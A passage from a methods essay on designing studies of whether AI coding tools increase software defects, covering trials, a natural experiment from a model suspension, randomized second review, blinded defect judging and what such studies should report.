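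Even with a thorough check of the finished scripts, a trial like METR's would show only how many faults people leave in one isolated piece of work. It couldn't show whether reviewers would have caught them, or whether the code would cause trouble when somebody changed it six months later. Each participant would also supply only one solution, so comparing the share of faulty solutions between groups would need hundreds of people.

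A trial that compares two models can't show whether AI adds defects. If developers introduce 5 defects per 100 tasks without AI, 8 with the older model and 7 with the newer one, the trial will correctly show that the newer model leads to fewer defects than the older one, but not that both lead to more defects than using no AI.

Sometimes an outside event changes access to a model without a trial. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive suspended access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. Access raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

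The users named Fable 5 in 82% of their pull requests before the suspension, 1% during it and 27% afterwards, so average use was about 54 points higher when they had access. Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives about 2.6 points for each pull request that used the model. Hua estimates 2.7, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The margin of error widens here, as it does in an encouragement trial.

Merging is a poor measure of quality in these data because, in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A study of defects could use the same interruption but follow the merged code for a year.

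### Randomizing review

A company worried about AI code may care more about how carefully to check it than about whether developers should use AI. It can randomly select finished changes for a second human review, without telling authors beforehand which ones. If the extra review halves later defects in AI-assisted changes but makes little difference to the others, the company can focus second reviews on AI-assisted changes.

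This experiment can run inside an encouragement trial and show whether more review would prevent the extra defects. It doesn't estimate the effect of AI, because AI use stays the same. The researchers should also count the reviewers' hours, since a second review of one change may leave less time for the next.

### From the first edit to the defect count

During the six months of work, an edit log on every developer's computer should record which lines each AI session wrote and which model it used. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version for the length of a trial, but the suspension of Fable 5 shows that researchers can't always do so. The log would at least show when developers switched models.

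The main comparison requires only the team and date of each bug-inducing commit, so it doesn't depend on the log. The log supplies the rate of AI use for the encouragement calculation and shows whether the extra defects are in code that AI wrote or in code that people wrote around it.

Researchers then follow every change for 12 months from its merge date, so the whole study takes 18 months. Xia and Miller note that most research on agents' code stops at the merge, and that the few studies that go further follow the code only briefly. A 12-month follow-up means the models will be out of date when the final results arrive. Publishing three-month results for both groups would give companies earlier evidence, but would miss faults that take longer to appear, like the one that brought down Microsoft 365.

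At the end of the year, the researchers should run the same search for bugs on a random sample of changes from each group, in case some teams have looked harder than others.

Two judges, working separately, should then decide whether each report describes a real defect in the code, rate the defect's severity on a scale fixed in advance, and group reports with the same root cause. A third judge settles disagreements. All three should see the report, the code and any fix, but not the author, the team or any line crediting an AI tool. A mistake and its copies in the same change count as one defect.

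Even with names hidden, judges may recognize an agent's code by its comments and habits. They should therefore also guess whether AI wrote each piece of code. If they usually guess right, the researchers can't rule out that the judges' opinions about AI affected their verdicts.

Tests can help the judges but shouldn't replace them. METR found that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agent-written pull requests that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. Passing the tests clearly didn't settle whether the code was good enough to merge, but maintainers can reject sound code, so the finding doesn't mean that half of the pull requests had defects.

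### A cheaper version for public repositories

Researchers without access to a company can apply much of this design to public code. They should start with projects that require contributors to disclose AI use, or that keep edit logs, because hidden AI use damages the comparison more than almost any other problem.

Researchers would match each AI-assisted change with a presumed human one from the same project, month and type of task. They should judge difficulty from the original bug report or feature request, without looking at the finished code, because AI may have affected the code's length. They would then follow both changes for exactly 12 months.

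The result still needs bounds for AI use that nobody disclosed. Suppose researchers find defects in 32 of 400 changes labelled as AI-assisted (8%) and 36 of 600 others (6%), and suspect that a third of those 600 were AI-assisted too. The answer depends on how often the 200 hidden AI changes were defective:

| Defect rate in hidden AI changes | All AI-assisted changes | Human changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
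| 4% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 0.95 |
| 8% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 1.6 |
| 12% | 9.3% | 3.0% | 3.1 |

If the labels are all correct, the ratio is 1.33, but the data also fit AI-assisted changes being slightly safer than human ones, or three times as likely to be defective. If only a tenth of the 600 were hidden AI changes, the same range of defect rates would give ratios between 1.2 and 1.6, which is narrow enough to be useful, at least before allowing for chance. Researchers could use projects with edit logs to choose realistic rates.

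People also need to check a random sample by hand. Suppose an automated tool traces bugs to 9% of AI-assisted changes and 6% of human ones. If judges confirm half of the AI cases but three quarters of the human ones, the confirmed rate is 4.5% in both groups. The judges should also read some changes the tool did not flag, in case it misses more bugs in one group.

The sample has to be fairly large. If Qi and colleagues' 30 fixes were a random sample, finding 14 that changed behaviour would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 64% among all such fixes. A few hundred changes from each group would be a more useful target, and checking them would still cost far less than an 18-month trial.

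Even a careful version of this study can't rule out that developers give AI the easier tasks in ways the matching misses. But it could show whether a trial is worth paying for and provide the defect rates needed to plan one.

### What any such study should report

- The quantity it estimates, what it compares AI use with, and whether the researchers fixed both before seeing the data
- The tools and model versions people used, with the dates of any changes
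- How much of the work in each group actually used AI, how the researchers know, and how much use they may have missed
- The number of teams, developers and tasks in each group, including tasks that people abandoned or the researchers excluded
- The follow-up time, and how hard people looked for defects in each group
- The rule for what counts as one defect, how often the judges agreed, and how often they guessed the code's origin
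- Defects by severity, per completed task and per line, with margins of error that allow for similar results within a team or project
- For a trial, the effect of being offered or encouraged to use the tool, alongside any estimate of the effect of using it
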